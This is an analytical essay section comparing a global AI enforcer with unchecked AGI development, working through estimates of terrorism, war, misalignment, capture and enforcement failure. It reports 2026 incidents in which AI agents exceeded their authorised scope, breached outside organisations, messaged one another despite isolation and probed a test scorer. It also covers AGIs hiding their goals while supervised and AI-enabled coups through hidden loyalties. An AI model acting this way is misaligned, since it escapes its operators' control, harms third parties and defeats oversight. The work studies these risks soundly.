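Kempkey and colleagues break the expected harm from terrorism into three factors: the rate of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the severity of a success. AI could raise any of them. They think AI-assisted planning will probably make attempts more frequent and more likely to succeed, but they are less sure that it will make successful attacks more severe, because physically carrying out an attack remains difficult. These judgements are about the direction of each change, not its size.

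The best evidence on success comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use the internet and language models available in mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the group with AI and 7 per cent of the group without it completed the core sequence, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible.

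This result is a good reason to doubt that last year's chatbots had already enabled beginners to make biological weapons, but it is much weaker evidence about the next ten years. So few people in either group completed the sequence that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The models are now more than a year old, and the participants were novices, whereas a terrorist group might recruit trained biologists. A superintelligence that could direct a laboratory or run its robots would also provide a different kind of help.

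People also pass on practical knowledge directly. Kempkey and colleagues cite Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, although the attacks had begun to multiply before those reports. This example involves the spread of human skill rather than AI, but a capable AI might someday teach the same sort of skill to people without combat experience.

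### Whether attack would beat defence

The case for an enforcer usually assumes that some future weapons will be *offence-dominant*, meaning that attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" is an extreme version of Bostrom's black ball, cheap to make and able to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity. Nielsen accepts that nobody knows of one. His candidates include a virus that spreads as easily as measles, kills as often as Ebola and passes between people without symptoms. Viruses with each of these traits exist, and biologists are gradually learning to combine traits. Another candidate is mirror bacteria, artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. Some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them and that they would spread unchecked through the biosphere.

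Some critics reply that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world. Nielsen responds with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with serious scientific training. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. According to a historian whom Nielsen cites, police later found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. But the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Aum is good evidence both that capable people sometimes want mass destruction and that money, science degrees and a stock of poison may not be enough to achieve it.

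Suppose that one person in ten million would try to end humanity if given the means. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance of success, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8 per cent. If AI raises each person's chance to 1 per cent, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The rarity of such people is therefore good protection only while the task remains very hard. But the attempts might not be independent, because a single defence, such as a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, could defeat hundreds of them.

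The record so far gives the critics some support. Dangerous materials have existed for decades, as have people who wished to use them, and no attack using them has devastated civilisation. Perhaps such attacks are harder than expected, the attackers less competent, or the police better at stopping them. Superintelligence could make attacks easier and attackers more competent, so the record is a weaker guide to a world that has it. Nielsen adds, much as Bostrom does, that ordinary competition for power could also end in disaster.

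The other main reply is that people can put defences in place first. LeCun expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter does, and he thinks countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. A related proposal, *defensive acceleration*, is to invest heavily in technologies that favour the defender. In biology, this would supplement more familiar measures, such as controls on laboratory equipment, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and police work.

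Nielsen considers this the best of the sceptical replies and expects it to work well in the short term. He doubts that it will keep working, because institutions need time to adapt and a superintelligence might produce new weapons too quickly. He also sees no reason why each attack should have a defence of similar cost. Barnett and Scher are similarly pessimistic about defensive acceleration, because biological weapons seem to them much easier to make than to defend against.

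The risk depends heavily on how much time defenders have. If open-weight models are several months behind the leading models, defenders could use the leading models to search for weaknesses before most attackers have anything as good. A few months may be long enough to protect software from cyberattacks, since companies can update it over the internet. But it is far too short to protect people from a new disease by installing air filters in most public buildings or vaccinating the world.

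A single weapon with no affordable defence could cause a catastrophe, so examples of successful defence don't show that unchecked proliferation is safe. But this doesn't mean that such a weapon exists, or that someone would find and use it before others could prevent its development. Many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria published a warning and publicly gave up the work. This kind of restraint helps as long as the work needs rare expertise, but it would fail if an AI system could do the work for anyone who asked.

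Those who think offence will win should also say how large the resulting disaster would be. A virus that killed half of humanity would count towards u only if the survivors died out or lost control to AI. The probability of a successful attack therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that it leads to one of those outcomes, and that chance may be small.

### War between rivals

A government that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance through AI has a reason to attack while it still can. A great power could also be drawn into somebody else's war. Kempkey and colleagues estimate this second risk by multiplying the rate of smaller wars by the share in which great powers take opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of crises that nobody defuses.

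Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the overall risk, but invented figures can illustrate the calculation. Suppose that ten smaller wars break out over some period, that great powers back opposing sides in 20 per cent of them, and that 10 per cent of those escalate to a crisis between the great powers. If diplomats defuse 90 per cent of such crises, the risk of a great-power war is about 2 per cent. If they defuse only 80 per cent, the risk doubles to about 4 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues worry that crises could become harder to defuse, because autonomous weapons could cut the time for decisions from hours to much less, and faked videos and other disinformation could make it harder for governments to believe one another. AI might also improve crisis management, for instance by helping to verify what had happened.

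History is little help in choosing the numbers. None of the Cold War's smaller conflicts led to a war between the great powers, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to constant management that sometimes barely succeeded, rather than to low risk. They also cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the count began in 1946.

A war of this kind could kill a very large number of people without ending humanity, so its direct contribution to u may be small. Its indirect contribution could be larger, because governments at war might deploy AI systems before testing them properly, or let them make decisions that people used to make. Kempkey and colleagues regard this as the most speculative of their arguments. An estimate that includes it should count the risk of a resulting AI takeover only once, under either war or loss of control.

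### What surveys can add

Because most of these quantities are uncertain, many writers turn to surveys of experts. Saeri and colleagues ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, working in universities, companies, governments and civil society, and held three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

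They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the risks that matter most here.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
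| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts evidently expect ordinary precautions to help a good deal, especially with reckless competition. They are less hopeful about concentration of power, which some thought would sustain itself. This matters to the choice between an enforcer and the present patchwork of laws, because the patchwork could become considerably safer without resorting to an enforcer. But the description of the second scenario was very short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

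None of these percentages is an estimate of u or t. "Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, and humanity could recover from most events of that size. "Concentration of power" includes unequal benefits and growing inequality as well as tyranny. The estimates also depend heavily on the threshold. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set it at around 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

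The compounding formula also cannot be used to combine the 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues explicitly reject this reading, because they never asked about the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also acknowledge that the participants were AI risk specialists, who may worry more than other experts, and had no record of accurate forecasting.

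*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports a different survey, in which the research group AI Impacts asked directly about the worst outcomes. The respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and they answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average was 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. The median had been 5 per cent the year before.

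The answers vary so much that the median is a poor summary. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the data from the 2023 round and found that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

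Well-known individuals are just as divided. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance above 10 per cent over the same period, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if anybody builds a superintelligence with present methods, while LeCun thinks such fears are overstated.

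The 10 per cent figure comes up often, but this does not show that it is about right, because the estimates may not be independent. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10 per cent, with far less variation than among the researchers. Eighteen per cent of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written. Their agreement therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence. Human experts who have read the same surveys may be repeating one another too.

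The survey's method has also drawn criticism. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The sample also probably includes too few researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question in the previous round, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes doubts about the method's robustness to misunderstandings. Opinion may also have shifted since 2024, when 34 per cent of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.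 The two surveys used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not have measured u. The question combines extinction with a permanent loss of human power, so some answers may include tyrannies that belong to t. The researchers were also predicting what will happen, not what would happen if nobody could stop a dangerous project. One of Hanania's readers observed that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Suppose a researcher puts the overall risk at 10 per cent, the chance that governments will restrain AI in time at 40 per cent, and the risk if they do at 2 per cent. The researcher must then put the risk if they do not at about 15 per cent, which is the figure to use for an unchecked world.

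Surveys can show that a substantial risk is a common view among people who know the technology, and that a confident estimate near zero or near 100 per cent needs a strong argument, but they can't show which argument is correct. To find the source of the disagreement, Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on a technology podcast. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. An estimate of u with explicit assumptions about such things is therefore more useful than a borrowed average, because others can see which assumption to dispute and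 what evidence would change it.

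## Estimating the risk that the enforcer itself brings

The probability *m* is the chance that an enforcer, of any kind someone might build, is misaligned and turns on people. If the enforcer is aligned, *c* is the chance that somebody captures it and uses it to rule everyone else. If it is aligned and not captured, *l* is the chance that it still fails to prevent a disaster.

Suppose, with invented figures, that m is 10 per cent, c is 20 per cent and l is 10 per cent. Of a hundred worlds that build an enforcer, 10 get a misaligned one. Somebody captures the enforcer in 18 of the other 90. Of the 72 that remain, about 7 suffer a catastrophe that the enforcer failed to prevent, and about 65 come through safely. Adding the three percentages would give 40 failures instead of 35. Because c applies only to enforcers that aren't misaligned, an estimate of it has to assume a machine that reliably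 does what its controllers tell it, and a would-be dictator would want such a machine.

Like u, m covers only failures that end in extinction or an AI takeover. It excludes lesser harms, such as an enforcer wrongly shutting down a few harmless laboratories.

### Misalignment

Muehlhauser and Salamon object that telling an AI Nanny to "stop other AGIs" is not enough, because a machine could do that by wrecking industry or killing the engineers. Its builders must also tell it not to harm human interests along the way, and define those interests precisely enough for a machine in control of the world to act on them. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that this is hard because moral philosophers have found no satisfactory formal statement of human values, and every theory they have proposed would have undesirable results if a superintelligence carried it out. For example, a machine told to satisfy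 people's preferences might alter their brains so that they wanted only what was easy to provide. The Nanny's builders would not have to design a good long-term future, but they would still have to define human interests correctly, and probably at the first attempt.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Muehlhauser and Salamon for a weaker version of the LessWrong objection, that it is unclear how much easier the Nanny's goals would be to define than those of a less restricted AGI. This version is easier to defend, and it still weakens Goertzel's argument, which requires the Nanny's goals to be significantly easier to define.

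Goertzel replies that the really thorny problem is keeping an AI's goals intact while it rewrites itself into something far more intelligent. His Nanny would not do that, so he regards building it as "merely" a very large and difficult engineering project. He also thinks it would be fairly simple to give an AGI the right goals if engineers could write them down explicitly, as in OpenCog, the system he was working on. He concedes that the problem might be more serious in an AGI that closely imitated the brain and that its designers understood only weakly. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that acquire their behaviour in training. They do not closely imitate the brain, but their developers understand their inner workings poorly, which makes them much closer to the case he conceded than to the explicit design he expected.

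Capping the machine's intelligence would help less than it seems to, as readers pointed out when Althaus (2011) posted the proposal on LessWrong in *LINK*. One reader thought a temporary cap sensible during development and testing, but argued that a capped AI with full control of the world would raise most of the same difficulties as an uncapped one. Its goals could drift even if it never rewrote itself, because the world changes, as do the meanings of the words that define those goals. A rule about "computers" written in 1900 would have applied to people who did sums for a living. The same reader found loopholes in the ban on anything that a strong majority would oppose. The machine could break an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces or present it in a way that won approval, and after decades of good service most people might trust it too much to object to anything. Allowing people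 to correct the machine has a similar weakness, since they could also change it for the worse.

Another reader thought the Nanny would be even harder to build than a friendly superintelligence, because it has to meet all the same requirements and also grant one specific wish. That seems too strong, because builders have fewer situations to test when a machine's job is limited, provided that the limits hold.

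Goertzel also denies that a Nanny would come to seek power for itself. He considers "power corrupts" a statement about human psychology, not a law about intelligent systems. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI system would try to acquire resources, but Goertzel takes this to apply only to systems that compete with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no such rivals. Sotala and Yampolskiy instead present Omohundro's argument as one that rests on ordinary microeconomics and holds with or without competitors. A machine without rivals could still have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

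A more promising reply is to build a far less capable enforcer. Turchin describes his AI police as an attempt at the safest and simplest form of Nanny, and says that China already has a similar but more limited system for preventing ordinary crime. Software that sorts satellite images or flags unusual chip purchases has no plans of its own, so it cannot act against its makers as a general intelligence might. For such a design, m could be very small.

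But narrow software serves whoever operates it, so its safety depends more on the operators, and c goes up. It might also be too weak for the job. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that humans and narrow AI could not keep AGIs in check indefinitely, because even gradual progress would eventually give AGIs great power. Enforcement would then require AGIs that were themselves safe. A narrow enforcer would therefore have to stop every AGI before its makers finished it, with no fallback if it missed one. If Yudkowsky is right that any AI able to stop all its makers' rivals could also kill everybody, no design can make both m and l small until somebody has solved alignment.

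### Why m rises with u

Whatever makes alignment hard for ordinary developers also makes it hard for the people who build an enforcer. Anyone who raises u because alignment looks difficult must therefore raise m too, or explain why the enforcer would be an exception.

Suppose the enforcer's builders run the same risk *p* as any other developer, so that *m* = *p*. Suppose also that the unchecked world has ten developers whose risks are independent. The compounding formula for many developers then gives *u* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

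| Risk per developer, and so m | u with ten developers | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | 65% | 55 |
| 20% | 89% | 69 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50 |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 10 |

If misalignment is the only risk considered, the enforcer has its greatest advantage when alignment is moderately hard, with a risk of about 23 per cent per developer. The advantage is smaller when alignment is easy, because ten developers are not very dangerous, and when it is extremely hard, because building a single powerful AI is nearly as deadly as building ten. Yudkowsky's view belongs near the extremely hard end of the table.

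The table also overstates the enforcer's advantage if developers tend to fail together. If all the risk comes from a flaw that every developer's methods share, m equals u no matter how hard alignment is. The enforcer then has no advantage in alignment risk, and it still brings the risk of capture.

There can be good reasons to set m below the risk from an ordinary developer. A project supported by several governments might have the best researchers and no competitors rushing it, and it might build a narrower system. But there are reasons to set m higher. A team trying to finish before anyone else builds AGI is in a race. And an ordinary developer's misaligned AI would have to defeat everyone else's defences to take over, whereas a misaligned enforcer would already control many of those defences.

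### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until recently, estimates of m rested almost entirely on theory, but there is now some evidence from systems in use. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised.

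Two laboratories' agents had already reached outside systems without permission. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Later the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

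This evidence is directly relevant to an enforcer, whose job would be to enter and disable other people's systems. Only its respect for the limits of its authority would distinguish that work from an attack on the world. The incidents also show that people may take a week to notice that something has gone wrong, which might be far too long if an enforcer controlled weapons. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

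A more capable AI is also not necessarily more obedient. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a trial of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of the runs. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

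These results may not apply directly to a purpose-built enforcer. The agents were general-purpose systems whose operators had told them to break into something as part of a hacking test, and some of the tests had faulty boundaries. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, which is very different from trying to seize power. An enforcer's builders could leave out many of a general-purpose agent's abilities and test the resulting system for years. The reports also don't include how many tasks agents completed without overstepping, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

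The incidents considerably raise the probability that an enforcer built with present methods would sometimes exceed its authority. To estimate m, that probability must be multiplied by the chance that overstepping leads to extinction or takeover, which is tiny for today's agents but would be larger for a machine with weapons and worldwide reach. The incidents are also a reason to raise u, since careless developers would be using similar agents, so they do little to show which option is safer.

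### Lowering the risk of misalignment

Procedures during development could reduce m. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a hypothetical AGI project directly controlled by the United States government, and most of them would suit the builders of an enforcer. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computation behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. At formal checkpoints, development could continue only if the team made a positive case that continuing was safe. A separate group would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and a board of technical experts would have the legal authority to refuse permission to continue.

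Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a channel for dissent that must resolve complaints, with a representative who speaks for complainants so they can stay anonymous. Urgent warnings could go through something like CRITIC, an American system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The most important recommendation may be that the project remain willing to give up. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is too hard for the builders, and that their tests would detect this in 80 per cent of such cases and never give a false alarm. Out of a hundred projects that acted on their test results, 40 would stop and 60 would go ahead. Ten of those 60 would launch a misaligned enforcer, so m would be 17 per cent instead of 50. The 40 that stopped would leave AGI proliferation unchecked,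 so a fair comparison has to include the risk from that proliferation.

All of these safeguards apply before launch. Once a misaligned machine controls the means of enforcement, no board can make it pause. Goertzel advises getting a feel for the Nanny before giving it too much power. Builders could do this by letting the system only observe at first, then block projects in a few countries that had agreed to this, and only later giving it the means to use force. But early good behaviour is imperfect evidence. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI with the wrong goals could behave well as long as people were supervising it, and could conceal its goals far better than a human could.

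### Capture

Dictators have always needed soldiers to carry weapons, officials to run ministries, and engineers to keep the electricity on, and coups have failed because too many of these people refused to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that controls the systems does not have to persuade anyone. The report describes three ways this could happen. Developers could build AI systems that obey the head of an institution instead of the law. Somebody could give the systems secret loyalties that inspectors fail to find. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan and carry out a seizure of power.

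An enforcer could be vulnerable in all three ways. Its commander might have the sole right to direct it, its builders could have added a hidden loyalty, and by design nobody else would have an AI able to resist it. And it would already have the surveillance and force that plotters would otherwise have to assemble themselves.

A lawful commander could capture the enforcer without a coup, by gradually widening the definition of a dangerous AI project until it covered the computers of an opposition party or a newspaper. A promise that the powers are temporary may offer little protection. A reader who replied to Althaus pointed out that Britain's present income tax began as a temporary measure in 1842, and that it still expires every year and the government renews it each time.

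The best available comparison of concentrated and divided control concerns a milder step than building an enforcer. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider combining all Western AGI development into a single project closely tied to the United States government. On two of the three issues they examine, they cannot tell whether this would help. Western companies would stop racing one another, but China might speed up in response. The project's secrets would probably be harder to steal, but thieves would have more reason to try.

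The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses, and a hidden loyalty in its systems would probably be harder to detect. It could keep its most advanced AI to itself because no competitor would be pressing it to sell. It would also become more entangled with the government, since the president can work more closely with one project than with several. All of this makes a coup more likely and leaves everyone outside the project with less access to advanced AI.

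Hadshar and Davidson call it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They consider safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and legally barring the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. A government can reverse such policies, whereas competing companies restrain one another because each has to survive. Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

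An enforcer would be more dangerous in this respect than a single Western project, because a working enforcer would have no rival, while the Western project would still face a Chinese one. But Hadshar and Davidson compare the single project with a handful of companies under government regulation, so their conclusion does not show that an enforcer would be worse than a world in which thousands of groups could build AGI.

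One reader objected that the conclusion depends on a low probability of AI takeover, which Hadshar and Davidson had not modelled. Concentrated human power is a danger only if humans remain in control of the AI. The objection is fair, and the definition of c allows for it. If m is 10 per cent, raising c from 10 to 30 per cent loses another 18 worlds in every hundred. If m is 80 per cent, the same increase loses only 4 more, because most of the worlds are already lost. People who expect alignment to be fairly easy therefore have the most reason to worry about capture, and making AI obedient would increase the share of the remaining danger that comes from the people who give the orders.

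### Putting a number on capture

Caplan's 2008 essay gives a more relevant estimate than the Delphi study's 18 per cent for concentration of power, which covered much more than tyranny and did not concern an enforcer. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease during that time, and 25 per cent if the number fell to one.

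He also gave estimates for two scenarios involving genetic screening for personality traits, which a regime might use to breed a more docile population. He put the probability at 3 per cent if such screening became cheap and accurate but people kept their reproductive freedom, and at 10 per cent if the same technology came with extensive government regulation.

Caplan, an economist, offered these figures as guesses. They are most useful for the 250-fold difference between the figures for many countries and for one. An enforcer would not abolish countries, so neither figure is an estimate of c. Which one is the better comparison depends on how much independence states would keep. If the enforcer dealt only with AI and left governments their armies, the world would remain closer to Caplan's world of many countries. If its commander could overrule any government on any subject, the world would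 effectively have one government. Caplan also excluded tyrannies that lasted less than a thousand years, so c could be higher than his figures if shorter ones count.

Another way to estimate c is from the annual risk of capture and the number of years the enforcer serves. An annual risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to 18 per cent over the two centuries of Goertzel's Nanny, and an annual risk of 1 per cent adds up to 87 per cent. Keeping c below 10 per cent for two hundred years would require an annual risk of about 0.05 per cent, or one capture in every two thousand years. Few human institutions have a record close to that. The annual risk might fall as people learned to guard the enforcer, or rise as they forgot why the safeguards were there. An estimate of c means little unless it states the period it covers, and a short term of service is one of the most effective ways to reduce c.

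Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, goes further by arguing that a world government strong enough to stop dangerous technologies could itself be a black ball, since Bostrom's urn contains every kind of invention, including new ways of organising people. He points out that many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that states were responsible for, often within their own borders. A world government would have to keep power to do its job, which would give it a reason to crush dissent even if its rulers were sincere. It would also have reason to keep the most dangerous weapons and AI for itself, and to hold back even harmless inventions, because a stagnant society is easier to control. Since special interests capture every existing state to some extent, Tabarrok sees no reason to expect that a world government would keep serving humanity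 as a whole.

This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that a body with the power to prevent a catastrophe will use it for that purpose, but it is weaker as a prediction of disaster. Many governments have overwhelming force within their territory and don't massacre anybody, although their citizens can usually leave and other states can put pressure on them. The argument also applies much less to an enforcer that deals only with AI than to a government with authority over everything. Tabarrok accepts that a more moderate increase in the policing of dangerous technologies might do some good.

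### Dividing control

The obvious protection against capture is to require several parties to agree before the enforcer acts. Suppose three governments share control of the enforcer, and over some period each has a 10 per cent chance of trying to misuse it. If all three must agree and they act independently, the chance of misuse falls to 0.1 per cent. But suppose each also has a 10 per cent chance of blocking a necessary action, perhaps because the offending project belongs to an ally. The chance that at least one blocks it is then 27 per cent. If only two of the three must agree, the chances of misuse and of a wrongful block are both 2.8 per cent. Dividing control therefore lowers c, but a badly chosen rule can raise l by more. These figures also assume the governments act independently, when two of them could conspire against the third.

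Other safeguards apply to the enforcer and its builders. Independent inspectors from rival countries could search the enforcer's training for hidden loyalties, since each would have a motive to find any that the others had planted. A written list of what the enforcer may not do, even if its commander asks, would make it harder to expand its powers gradually. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralised project prepare for an internal power grab as it would for model theft.

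Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no single country has all of them. An enforcer that depended on equipment in several countries would be harder to seize, because any of those countries could cut off its supplies. The paper also recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This would help people resist a tyrant, but it is harder to reconcile with an enforcer, which would exist to restrict that kind of access.

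### Failure at the job

An enforcer fails in the sense that l measures only if it misses a project and that project goes on to cause a catastrophe. So l depends on how many projects the enforcer misses and how dangerous they are.

In the earlier example, a hundred developers with independent risks of 3 per cent each together pose a risk of 95 per cent. If an enforcer stops 95 of them, and the five it misses still carry a risk of 3 per cent each, the total falls to 14 per cent. But those five are probably more dangerous than the rest, because people who hide from a worldwide police force cannot ask outside experts to check their work and have already shown that they will take risks. If each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is 41 per cent.

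Sotala and Yampolskiy report that several writers consider AGI much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons, because it needs less infrastructure. But they add that cutting-edge research tends to require large investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. The largest AI projects today fit that description. Goertzel argues that a Nanny would notice anything people tried to build, just as an intelligent person would notice what a room full of chimpanzees was up to. This analogy works only while the enforcer is much more intelligent than its opponents. A hidden project with a capable AI of its own, or a state that had stolen a copy of the enforcer, would be much harder to supervise.

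Falling compute needs would steadily weaken the enforcer's position. If the computation needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years, and a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3. The trend may well slow before then, and an enforcer could slow it by suppressing research into better methods. But it would then have to police ideas as well as data centres, and ideas are easier to hide.

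Smaller projects might also be quicker. Suppose an enforcer has a 50 per cent chance each year of finding any hidden project. A four-year project then has about a 6 per cent chance of finishing undetected, while a one-year project has a 50 per cent chance. An enforcer that never changes could therefore be nearly perfect in its first decade and close to useless in its third, as projects become smaller and quicker.

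States that refuse to cooperate present a different problem, because the enforcer may know exactly where their projects are. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that limits on everyone else could even encourage such a state, since it would have more to gain from building AGI first. If the state has nuclear weapons, the enforcer must either risk a nuclear war, which would also count towards l, or let the project continue. An enforcer that always backs down has not stopped proliferation, and has handed the lead to the government least willing to accept limits. Separately, a rival might start a war to prevent anyone from building the enforcer.

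Even an enforcer that could see everything might not recognise a violation. Goertzel and a co-author, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, point out that there is no clear boundary between narrow AI and AGI and that attempts to draw one have failed. An enforcer might therefore approve a project that turned out to be far more capable than anyone expected. If it banned everything doubtful, it would make fewer such mistakes, but it would stop a great deal of useful work and could lose the public support it needs. Sotala and Yampolskiy report one writer's warning that people would sabotage a surveillance system on a large scale if it violated their privacy too much.

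Several measures would lower l, though most have drawbacks. Better surveillance would find more projects, but it would also give more power to anyone who seized control of the enforcer. A more intelligent enforcer would be harder to deceive but also harder to align. Chip controls would delay projects while intruding less on privacy, but the delay would shrink as compute needs fell. More states might open their laboratories to a machine inspector that could see everything but report only violations, an idea Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute to Carl Shulman, if they trusted it with their other secrets.

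Defences outside the enforcer are the main exception. Vaccines, secure software and emergency plans would make a missed project less likely to end in catastrophe, without giving the enforcer or its commander more power. They would also lower u, so a comparison that includes them when estimating l must also include them when estimating u.

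## How bad each outcome would be and whether it could be undone

The probabilities u, t, m, c and l measure how likely each option is to end badly, but some bad endings may be far worse than others. The two compared here are extinction and a tyranny in which everyone obeys one ruler. On the scale used here, extinction is worth 0, a good future is worth 1, and a permanent tyranny is worth *v*, which is negative if it would be worse than extinction. The probability that people later end a tyranny is *r*.

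Writers often confuse these two questions. Someone who calls a global dictatorship "as bad as extinction" may mean that life under it would be worthless, which is a claim about v, or that nobody could ever escape it, which is a claim about r. Different measures also affect each number. For example, guaranteeing everyone an income would raise v, and an effective expiry date would raise r.

### How tyrannies have ended

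Extinction is permanent, but people have recovered from past tyrannies, which usually ended because the ruler died, the people revolted, the ruler's supporters split, or foreigners intervened. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (written in 2022, released by Forethought in 2023), collects some examples. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime by living better than its members do. Caplan argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

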